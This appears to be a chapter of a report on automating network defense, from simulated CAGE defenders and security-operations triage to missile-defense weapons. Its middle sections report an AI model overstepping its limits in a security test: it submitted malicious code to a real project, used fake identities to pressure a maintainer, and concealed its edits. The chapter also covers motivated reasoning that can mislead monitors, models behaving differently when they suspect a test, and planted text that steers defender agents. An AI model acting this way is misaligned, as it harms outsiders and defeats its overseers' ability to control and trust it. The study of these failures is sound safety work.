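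The attacker follows a script with a table of odds for its next move on each computer it has found. For example, when the standard attacker fully controls a computer but has not finished exploring the surrounding network, it explores half the time and does damage the other half. It doesn't study the defender or change its odds after a failure. A good score shows that a system can respond sensibly to uncertain evidence, but is little indication of how it would cope with an opponent who plans around it.

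### Learned defenders and teams of specialists

Most research on automated network defense uses reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many simulated episodes and training makes the choices that led to better scores more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the defender's observations to actions.

Dividing the job among several policies has worked well. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first challenge trained one policy against each of two scripted attackers, and a third only to choose between those two policies. The organizers reported in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) that such hierarchies also did best in the second challenge.

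*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) used expert knowledge to divide the defense task in the fourth CAGE Challenge into subtasks, then trained a policy for each and a master policy to choose among them. The hierarchy learned faster than a single policy, and one version, H-MARL Expert, consistently beat the baselines. This is some evidence against Ngo's doubt that complex work divides neatly, although the task is small. The master policy resembles the overseer that Ngo expected such a system to need, but it can only choose which specialist policy to use.

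Learned policies have done less well against hand-written rules. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the best learned entry in the fourth challenge came fifth.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran the two learned defenders that later researchers usually use for comparison and got scores close to the published ones. They also tested both against a more damaging attacker they designed.

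| Defender | Design | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the damaging attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Policy that represents the network as a graph | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | Master policy and specialists | −136 | −843 |

Forty of the 51 points in H-MARL Expert's lead against the standard attacker come from one scoring rule, so the lead is weaker evidence for specialists than its size suggests. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. H-MARL Expert gives far fewer of these orders, which a company might well prefer because restoring a computer interrupts work. Without the penalty, the two defenders would be only about 11 points apart.

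The same penalty can change a score without any change in the defense. A blue agent can't start a new action until it finishes its current one. If it gets a new order in the meantime, the simulator silently discards the order, but still applies the penalty if the order was to restore. Both defenders have a check that prevents this. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell by another 146 points, although it did the same things on the network at every step.

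Luck also affects the rankings. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 15 points over the same 100 episodes because the policy makes some choices at random, while first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard were less than 5 points apart. Scores also varied between training runs, from −190 to −317 across three runs of a corrected version of KEEP's method.

### Does planning ahead help?

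KEEP and H-MARL Expert mainly react. They were trained to do well over a whole episode, but in use they pick each action without working through its possible consequences. A planning defender compares sequences of future moves before it acts, which makes it more clearly goal-directed. If planning defenders did much better, that would be evidence that good defense needs agency.

The simulations have not shown that planning gives defenders an advantage. One defender uses tree search, a method that explores branching sequences of moves, and its developers credited the method with the difference between its score and a published one. Rice and colleagues found that none of the five published comparison tables they examined gave all the details needed to make its numbers comparable, such as which version of a defender the researchers ran and how they handled random choices. Differences in scoring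 or luck could produce a gap that looks like the effect of planning.

### New attackers and real networks

The damaging attacker in the table has the same moves as the standard one, with different odds. In the situation described earlier, it does damage 95% of the time instead of half. It also tends to return to computers it already controls. Both defenders lost about six times as many points to it. Some of that increase would have affected any defender, because this attacker does more harm once inside. H-MARL Expert kept its lead, which supports its developers' finding that the method generalizes across attackers, but a defender can keep its rank and still protect the network badly.

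Rice and colleagues also added a scripted supervisor that could override the learned defenders. The simulator discarded any order that arrived before an agent was free. Making the supervisor wait until then improved KEEP's score against the damaging attacker by 173 points and H-MARL Expert's by 316, and the penalty for restoring explained only a small part of these gains. People supervising a fast system could also give orders too early if their screens don't show what it is already doing.

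Errors in a simulator can also distort what a policy learns. *CybORG++* (2024) found many faults in the software for the second challenge, including a decoy that the simulator identified as a different one, and concluded that the faults had probably influenced the defenders' strategies. A strategy learned from such a fault might be useless on a real network.

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Organizations automate some responses with fixed playbooks that isolate or reinstall a computer when a known sign of attack appears. The simulations show that automated defenders can beat simple baselines in a small, artificial network, but not how well they would protect a real one.

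Language models might avoid some of the training problem because they already have general knowledge of computers and attacks. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 replaced trained policies in the fourth challenge. They faced attackers that scanned quickly, scanned stealthily or targeted critical services. Much stronger models were available by late 2026, so the experiment is a poor guide to what language models can do now, but it illustrates a simple way to limit a model. The model chose an action at each step and the simulator carried it out, so the model could affect only the simulated network.

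### When models acted outside a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test with much looser limits. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which models had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. This was an attacker's task, but defenders use similar models to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

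AISI had left internet access on, partly so that the models could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. The instructions did not tell the models to avoid using the internet against other people.

Models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten runs, nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

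The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring eventually flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had given the models the internet connection, so they had not broken out of the test computers. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called its model's behavior severe.

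The test had several of the limits that were supposed to make a service safe. Each run had a set task with a clear end, and nobody had asked the model to gain power or protect itself. The task still gave it a reason to deceive people. Shah had warned that a bounded service might adopt dangerous subgoals if they helped it finish its task. AISI traced the behavior partly to the difficulty of the challenge. In some runs a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible within the rules, but the model sometimes went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed.

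The runs were supposed to be separate, but internet access undermined that limit too. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. A service that keeps no memory between runs can still pass information to later runs if it can write somewhere they can read.

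### Would clearer information have stopped it?

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple misunderstanding caused its behaviour. They replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access, where the model continued from a summary of earlier work. They made as many as 16 edits to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

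After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered a direct question correctly, saying that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack, rather than more facts, reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behavior "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 repeatedly gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favored continuing the task. Bad arguments like these can mislead monitors that read a model's reasoning by making a harmful action look acceptable. Anthropic had concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would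 probably have missed similar behavior in another incident.

The investigators then ran a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
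| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

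GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. It held back mostly because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if an attack were easy.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a point of disagreement between AISI and Anthropic.

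### Reading the later sandbox figures

Later tests measured a simpler kind of overreach. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and recorded how often models placed in it used credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

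The drop from 39% is large, but test awareness makes it hard to interpret. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share *s* of scenarios. If it oversteps in a share *u* of the others, the measured rate is

(1 − *s*) × *u*.

With a measured rate of 3.1%, *u* (the rate when the model suspects no test) would be about 5% if the model suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, and 31% if it suspected one in 90%. The 31% rate would be nearly as bad as Mythos 5's measured rate.

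The 43% comes from a different set of tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit found signs that test awareness shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

Suspicion can also make a result look worse than it should, because a model that thinks its targets are fake may attack expecting no harm. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. However, Mythos 5 wrongly held a similar belief in July.

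### Limits from the model and limits from permissions

A service built on a general model gets some restraint from the model's training, and instructions can strengthen it. But the tests do not show that this restraint is reliable enough to serve as a limit. If a service ran 1,000 jobs a day that resembled the tests, a 3% rate of overstepping would mean about 30 incidents a day. An attacker could also try to create the situations in which the model is most likely to overstep.

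Permissions set by people are more reliable because they hold whatever the model concludes. The CAGE defenders could reach only a simulated network, and the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge could submit answers only to a scoring server. If AISI had allowed downloads only from a short list of approved sites, Mythos 5 could have made the same bad arguments without reaching the maintainer. AISI concluded in its report that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". In October, AISI (2026) repeated that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

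A permission only works if somebody enforces it correctly. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Active monitoring can catch some of these mistakes. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and finer controls on network access.

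Strict permissions are harder to set for real defensive work than for a test. A service that responds to intrusions may need the power to disconnect computers, and no list of allowed actions can ensure that it disconnects the right ones. Restricting its actions limits the damage from a mistake, but the quality of the defense still depends on the model's judgment or on a person who checks it.

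## Security operations centers divided into detection, triage and response

Many organizations defend their live networks with a security operations center, the team and tools that watch for intrusions and respond to them. These centers already divide the work between software and people. Most of their stages look like bounded services, because each takes a defined input and produces a defined result. Response fits least well, because it changes systems that people are using.

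### One alert from log to rule

Suppose a laptop on a university network connects to an unfamiliar server. The firewall logs the connection, and a security information and event management (SIEM) platform copies the log into a central store. In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that gaps in log collection create blind spots. If an organization collects logs from only 10 of the 12 servers that manage its accounts, the platform cannot detect anything that happens on the other two.

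The platform compares the logs with its rules and a baseline of normal activity. One rule matches the connection and produces an alert. In triage, the first review of an alert, an analyst closes it or escalates it for deeper investigation. If the analyst closes a genuine alert by mistake, it may get no further review.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university's center gathered context during an investigation. They checked the outside server's reputation, searched the logs for the internal address that had contacted it, found which device held that address at the time, and identified the device's owner. Each lookup depended on the one before, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next.

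If the laptop seems compromised, the center contains it, for example by cutting it off from the network or disabling its owner's account. Some centers automate this with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs a fixed list of steps, called a playbook, for each kind of event. Staff then clean the laptop and reconnect it. If the alert was false, an engineer may adjust the rule that produced it.

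Centers and products vary, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

| Stage | What runs automatically | What software may read | What software may change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting logs | Almost everything | Logs from connected systems | Only the central store | Staff choose the sources |
| Detection | Rules and trained models | Collected logs, reports on known threats | Nothing; it raises alerts | Staff write or buy the rules |
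| Triage | Sorting, some closing of routine alerts | The alert and related logs | An alert's status, where staff allow it | Usually an analyst |
| Investigation | Lookups and draft reports | Logs, device and account records, outside databases | Nothing, if its tools are read-only | An analyst accepts or rejects the draft |
| Containment | Selected actions | Evidence pooled from several tools | Network connections and accounts | Staff, either in advance or each time |
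| Recovery | Little | The affected systems | Limited settings, in some designs | Staff |
| Rule updates | Updates from vendors | Past alerts and their outcomes | Detection rules | Engineers or the vendor |

### Why triage came first

Suppose the center's platform processes a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its rules detect 99% of malicious events and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, they catch 9.9 malicious events a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms (999,990 × 0.001), so only about one alert in 100 is genuine.

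Catching more attacks would barely change this, since a perfect detector would find only one more malicious event every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave 100 false alarms for about ten true ones. For half the alerts to be genuine, the rules could flag at most one harmless event in 100,000.

People have to deal with the false alarms. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations centers, assumes that a low-severity alert takes 10 minutes to handle, a medium one 30 and a high one 60. Senior practitioners reviewed these estimates, which are based on experience because there is no standard way to measure the effort. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 false alarms a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. At 30 minutes each, they would take 500 hours.

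In the model, half of that time goes to analysis, 30% to documentation and 20% to the initial triage. Much of the work is therefore reading text from several systems and writing more text, which language models do well. A bad draft also does little harm if an analyst reads it before acting. Triage and the investigation that supports it were the obvious first job for language models because the work is high-volume, text-based and low-stakes.

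*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They most often asked it to explain a command (31%) or to write or edit text (22%), and only some kept using it.

### What happened when analysts had an AI assistant

Banstola and colleagues went further with the Companion, an assistant that carried out the whole chain of lookups and drafted a report. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at the university center during the 14-month study and built the assistant. Its tools were read-only, so a failed run could waste time but not alter the network. It ran on the center's own hardware, which kept sensitive data inside the organization.

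For the last four months, experienced analysts could use it on live alerts. In the 108 cases the researchers examined, analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 but agreed with its verdict in only 72. In 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended, often keeping nearly all the evidence. This division of labor is useful, and it suggests that gathering evidence was easier to hand over than judging it.

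Local knowledge explains part of the gap. The Companion rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which detects a tool for making a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often used such tools, but that fact wasn't in any database available to the Companion.

Banstola and colleagues also estimated a time saving of 30% to 50%. The three heaviest users had median closing times of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. Before the trial, they had estimated that manual work took 10 to 20 minutes, about 15 minutes, and either 8 minutes for a routine alert or 20 to 30 for a complex one, respectively. The third analyst's measured times do not clearly show any saving. The 30% to 50% figure depends heavily on the analysts' own estimates of manual work, and analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion.

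*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) reports a much larger gain from an automated pipeline, which cut average triage time from about four hours to under ten minutes. According to *From Hype to ROI*, industry figures usually include the time an alert spends waiting as well as the time someone spends working on it, so this drop may not save analysts four hours of work per alert. The pipeline had a false-positive rate of 12%. At that rate, it would raise 120,000 false alarms if it judged every event in the million-event example, but would leave about 120 if used only on the 1,000 false alarms that the first detector raised.

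### Missed attacks

The university study could not measure missed attacks, because nobody independently checked the cases that analysts closed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured them in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* by replaying four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. They used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, to test five common ways of organizing a language model's work. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and could search the surrounding logs.

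Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. At that rate, the center in the earlier example would dismiss about four of its ten genuine alerts every day. The models often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search did. Asking a model to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

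Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four models in a system called AIDA. One model plans the investigation and commits to a conclusion, a second runs the searches, a third challenges the conclusion without seeing the private reasoning behind it, and a fourth decides or orders another round. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, about the same as the share that came from the attack. The third model resembles the critics Drexler proposed, which would have opposed roles and limited information.

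Those numbers make AIDA look better than it would in real work. In the sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA. Nobody could have written the script without knowing the answers, but few of the attack alerts came from the rules real analysts struggle with most, which fire on both attacks and ordinary work. The comparison between the designs is more informative, because all of them used the same model on the same alerts.

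Analysts who use such a system every day may stop checking it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners at several centers, found that over-reliance was a central concern. In the university study, one analyst said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Another asked the Companion where a web address came from and discovered that it had invented the address.

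### Three ways to authorize a response

Mistakes by containment software change the network directly, while triage software can be wrong without changing it. A center can require a person to approve each containment action, approve certain kinds of action in advance, or let the software take any action it determines is necessary.

Designers increasingly mix these arrangements depending on how much harm an action could do. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), software may read logs freely but may take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, only after a second AI agent checks the reasoning. An analyst must click a button to approve the most consequential commands. *AgentSOC* (2026) keeps human approval but ranks the options by their likely effect on the attack and the downtime they would cause, much as Drexler's planner would give a commander a short list.

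Microsoft already sells preapproved containment through a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines evidence from email, accounts and devices. It can block a device's communications or disable a user's account during an attack. Staff can undo every action and exempt particular accounts or machines, and they keep control of investigation and recovery. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, containment runs without manual approval even on devices set to "semi" automation. To prevent it on a group of devices, an administrator has to choose "no automated response".

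Microsoft says that at least 99% of its containment decisions are correct, but this is its own figure and does not measure how many attacks the feature misses. To act automatically with 99% confidence, the feature must raise the odds that an alert is genuine from about 1 to 100, as in the million-event example, to 99 to 1. The additional evidence must therefore be about 10,000 times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity, which is why the feature combines several sources.

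The right threshold depends on the action. If *P* is the chance that an attack is real and *C* is the cost of containing a harmless system, automatic containment pays when the loss it would prevent exceeds

*C*(1 − *P*)/*P*.

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop wastes one hour of work, and wrongly isolating a payroll server wastes 5,000. If an alert is 99% likely to be genuine, isolating the laptop is worthwhile if stopping a real attack would save more than about 36 seconds of work, and isolating the server is worthwhile if it would save more than about 50 hours. For a raw alert with a 1% chance of being genuine, those thresholds rise to 99 hours and 495,000 hours. A center could sensibly let software isolate laptops on much weaker evidence than it requires for servers.

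The argument for approving such actions in advance is speed. In one attack that Microsoft describes, intruders tried to encrypt devices about half an hour after their activity began, but the feature had already contained the account they were using. Approval would have come too late if the request had waited 40 minutes in a queue.

| Arrangement | Delay before acting | Damage from a mistake | Main weakness |
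|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | Minutes or hours, depending on who is free | Usually one action, which a person had a chance to stop | The attack spreads while the request waits |
| Preapproved actions | Seconds or minutes | Limited by the list of actions and the ability to undo them | An attacker may need a response that is not on the list |
| Open authority | Seconds or minutes | Anything the software can reach | One bad judgment can lead to many harmful actions |

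An error by one supplier can also affect many organizations at once, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in 2024. Microsoft lowers this risk by testing new detectors in an audit mode and releasing them gradually.

### Models with the power to contain

*OpenSec* (Jarrod Barnes, 2026) tested how language models use containment powers when nobody has to approve their actions. In each simulated incident, an attacker moved from a forged e-mail to a stolen password and then toward stealing data. The defending model had 15 steps to read evidence, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset accounts. Four models each played 40 incidents.

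| Model | Incidents where it contained something | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containments as a share of incidents where it acted | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly. They also acted against harmless systems. Barnes presents Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer errors overall. But it made at least one error in 72% of the incidents where it acted, close to the rates for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Its advantage came mostly from acting less often, and it took no containment action in 15 of the 40 incidents.

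The models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. A center could enforce that check with software that refuses any order to isolate a computer until the model has retrieved a reliable record about that computer. The models date from late 2025 and newer ones may show more restraint, but an enforced check would work with any model.

### When the attacker supplies the evidence

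Attackers can get planted text of the kind that Schneier and Raghavan warned about to a defender through any e-mail, file name or web request they write. In Barnes's simulations, planted text that fitted the incident steered the models' actions in 15% to 25% of episodes, while crude commands worked in at most 7%.

False evidence can make defensive software ignore a real attack or damage its owner's systems. Limiting the software to read-only tools prevents the damage, but an attacker can still use false evidence to make it classify an intrusion as routine maintenance. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that a compromised agent could act like a malicious insider, disabling defenses while seeming to work normally. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive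 tasks and never giving them broad access.

Human approval helps less if the approver sees only the AI's summary, because the attacker may have influenced the summary too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that the approver see the evidence and form a view before seeing the recommendation. This takes time, so it suits a decision about isolating a payroll server better than one about isolating a laptop. For laptops, a fixed limit on how many machines the software can isolate protects better than a rushed approval.

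### The dispute over human approval

In September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post by one of its senior officials, Dave Chismon. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's argument that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas defense often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a failed defensive action can take down the systems it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

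Heaton (2026) argues in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that small businesses often have to wait for a budget, a time when systems can go offline for updates, or permission to change a firewall before they can strengthen their defenses, and that an AI product provides none of these.

Others want machines to do more. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece, says defenders must answer AI agents with equally agentic defenses. The NCSC itself is building Cyber Shield, a national program that uses AI agents to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. Computer Weekly reports that another NCSC official, Peter Haigh, envisaged agents that defend networks without necessarily needing human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* adds that individual organizations would control the agents.

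Chismon's argument is strongest for patches and firewall changes, whose side effects are hard to predict. It is much weaker for isolating one laptop, because staff can see the effect at once and reverse it. A person can be accountable for a preapproved action by setting its limits beforehand. The NCSC's own framework supports this distinction, since its criteria for automation are reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a center could preapprove isolating laptops while requiring a person to approve every firewall change.

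The case for open authority depends on attacks becoming too fast and varied for such lists. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow, and says making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy remains an unsolved problem.

### Software that edits its own rules

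Recovery and rule updates get less attention than containment, but they may do more to loosen the limits on a defensive system. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) describes three levels of autonomy for systems that recover from attacks. At the lowest level, the software mainly keeps logs. At the middle level, it can make limited configuration changes but needs human approval for several kinds of action. At the highest level, it makes high-stakes decisions without people and can change its own predefined rules.

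Badly tuned detection rules cause false alarms, and engineers lose time correcting the rules, so a center has good reason to want help tuning them. But software that both closes alerts and edits rules can reduce its workload by silencing whichever rules produce the most alerts. An attacker could trigger a rule with harmless activity until the software turned it off, then use the method the rule was written to catch.

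A security operations center can separate updating its rules from responding to attacks. One service would propose a new rule, another would test it on recorded logs that contain known attacks, and an engineer would decide whether to install it. Each update would remain a bounded task, and the software that responds to attacks could not rewrite its own limits. The test would still miss any weakness that only a new kind of attack would reveal.

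## The record of automated weapon defenses

A wrong automatic response in a security operations center usually locks somebody out of a computer, but navies and armies have risked far worse errors to gain speed. Since 1980 the US Navy has armed ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can track an incoming missile and shoot at it without a person approving the shot. Mines, which also kill without approval, are older but do not aim. Phalanx and the land-based systems that followed it are the longest-running case of lethal defense at machine speed with very little agency.

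### From detection to firing

Phalanx is a warship's last defense against missiles that its other weapons have missed. One radar searches the sky, and a computer checks whether an object is moving fast enough, and on the right sort of path, to be an attack. While the gun fires, a second radar follows both the object and the bullets so that the computer can correct the aim. On its quickest setting, Phalanx can fire two seconds after it detects a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

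If a missile flies 5 meters above the sea at 300 meters a second, the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar 15 meters up until it is about 25 kilometers away. It then reaches the ship in about 84 seconds. The Phalanx gun works only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometers, which the missile covers in five seconds. The gun can fire 250 rounds in that time, at 3,000 rounds a minute. If a person took those five seconds to approve the shot, the missile would reach the ship before the gun could fire.

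Patriot, an American system that many other countries also use, protects areas on land with interceptor missiles. Its computer compares the speed, height and path of each object on the radar with stored profiles. The battery also sends an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A symbol on the crew's screen then shows how the computer classified the object. The crew can order the launch, or leave the battery in an automatic mode that launches unless they stop it. They may have a minute or less to decide.

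Iron Dome, which Israel has used since 2011, stops short-range rockets. Its radar tracks a rocket soon after launch, and a computer works out where it will land. The system launches an interceptor only if the rocket is heading for a protected area.

The calculation is possible because an unguided rocket simply falls once its fuel runs out. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that leaves the ground at speed *v* and angle θ travels a distance of

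*v*² sin(2θ)/*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 meters a second and 45 degrees, it lands 9.2 kilometers away after 43 seconds. Measuring its speed wrongly by 1% shifts the predicted landing point by only about 180 meters. The defender doesn't need to know what the people who launched it were thinking.

### What the envelope consists of

Designers, commanders and crews each set part of the weapon's operating envelope. Designers fix the stored profiles, commanders decide where to put the weapon and when it may fire, and crews switch it between modes.

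| Part of the envelope | Phalanx | Patriot | Iron Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | About 1.5 km around the ship | The sky within reach of the battery, over assigned areas | Protected areas on the ground |
| Period | While the crew has the gun switched to fire | While the battery is on duty | While the battery is on duty |
| Target | Fast objects on a threatening path | Objects that match a stored profile and do not answer IFF | Rockets whose path ends in a protected area |
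| Allowed action | Fire the gun at the object | Launch interceptors at the object | Launch interceptors at the rocket |
| Person | Chooses the mode and can stop the gun | Orders the launch or can stop it | Supervises and can stop a launch |

These weapons partly relax two of the six limits, duration and authority. They can stay on for days and kill without fresh approval. The other four limits remain tight. Each weapon does one task, carries nothing over from one attack to the next and can't use anything beyond its own radar and ammunition. When several missiles arrive together, software may rank them by danger, which takes a small amount of planning over a few seconds. The software has no goal that staying switched on would help it achieve.

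When a person decides whether a defensive weapon fires automatically, it may not fire at a real attack, the opposite error from a wrongful shootdown. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew had not set the ship's Phalanx to fire automatically, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

### Counting what the weapons stopped

Success rates for these systems depend heavily on which missiles are counted. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reported that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of the nine as successes and the other as a probable success. It also said that these were all the missiles that had threatened areas Patriot was assigned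 to protect.

*Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, found 23 Iraqi launches listed in the Army's own account. Patriot's nine interceptions were 100% of the nine missiles it engaged, but 39% of the 23 launched. The lower figure understates Patriot's performance, since it includes a missile that blew itself up shortly after launch. But the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* noted that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot had failed to target several missiles fired at American forces and Kuwait.

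The record from the 1991 Gulf War is even less certain. Patriot crews mostly operated without data recorders, apparently because they feared the recorders would cause malfunctions, so many of the engagements cannot be reconstructed in detail.

Israel's military has put Iron Dome's success rate at about 90%, but that figure counts only the rockets the system tried to intercept. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued from videos of early interceptions that the true rate was far lower. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, which longer-range Israeli and American systems had to defend against. Israel's military reported intercepting more than 80% of them, though dozens got through.

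A propeller-driven attack drone of the kind Russia sends against Ukraine flies at about 50 meters a second, so it takes more than eight minutes to cover the 25 kilometers that the missile crossed in 84 seconds. That gives a person time to approve a shot at one drone. Ukraine's small interceptor drones rely on this time, since a pilot usually steers them most of the way to the target. The pressure to automate comes from many drones arriving at once, because a crew that can handle one drone in eight minutes may be unable to handle 50.

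*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to speed up the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Faster approval could leave less time to find out whether a new weapon mistakes friendly aircraft for drones.

### The plane towing the target

On June 4, 1996, an American A-6E Intruder attack plane was towing a target over the Pacific so that the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* could practice with its Phalanx. The gun shot down the plane. Both crew members ejected and survived.

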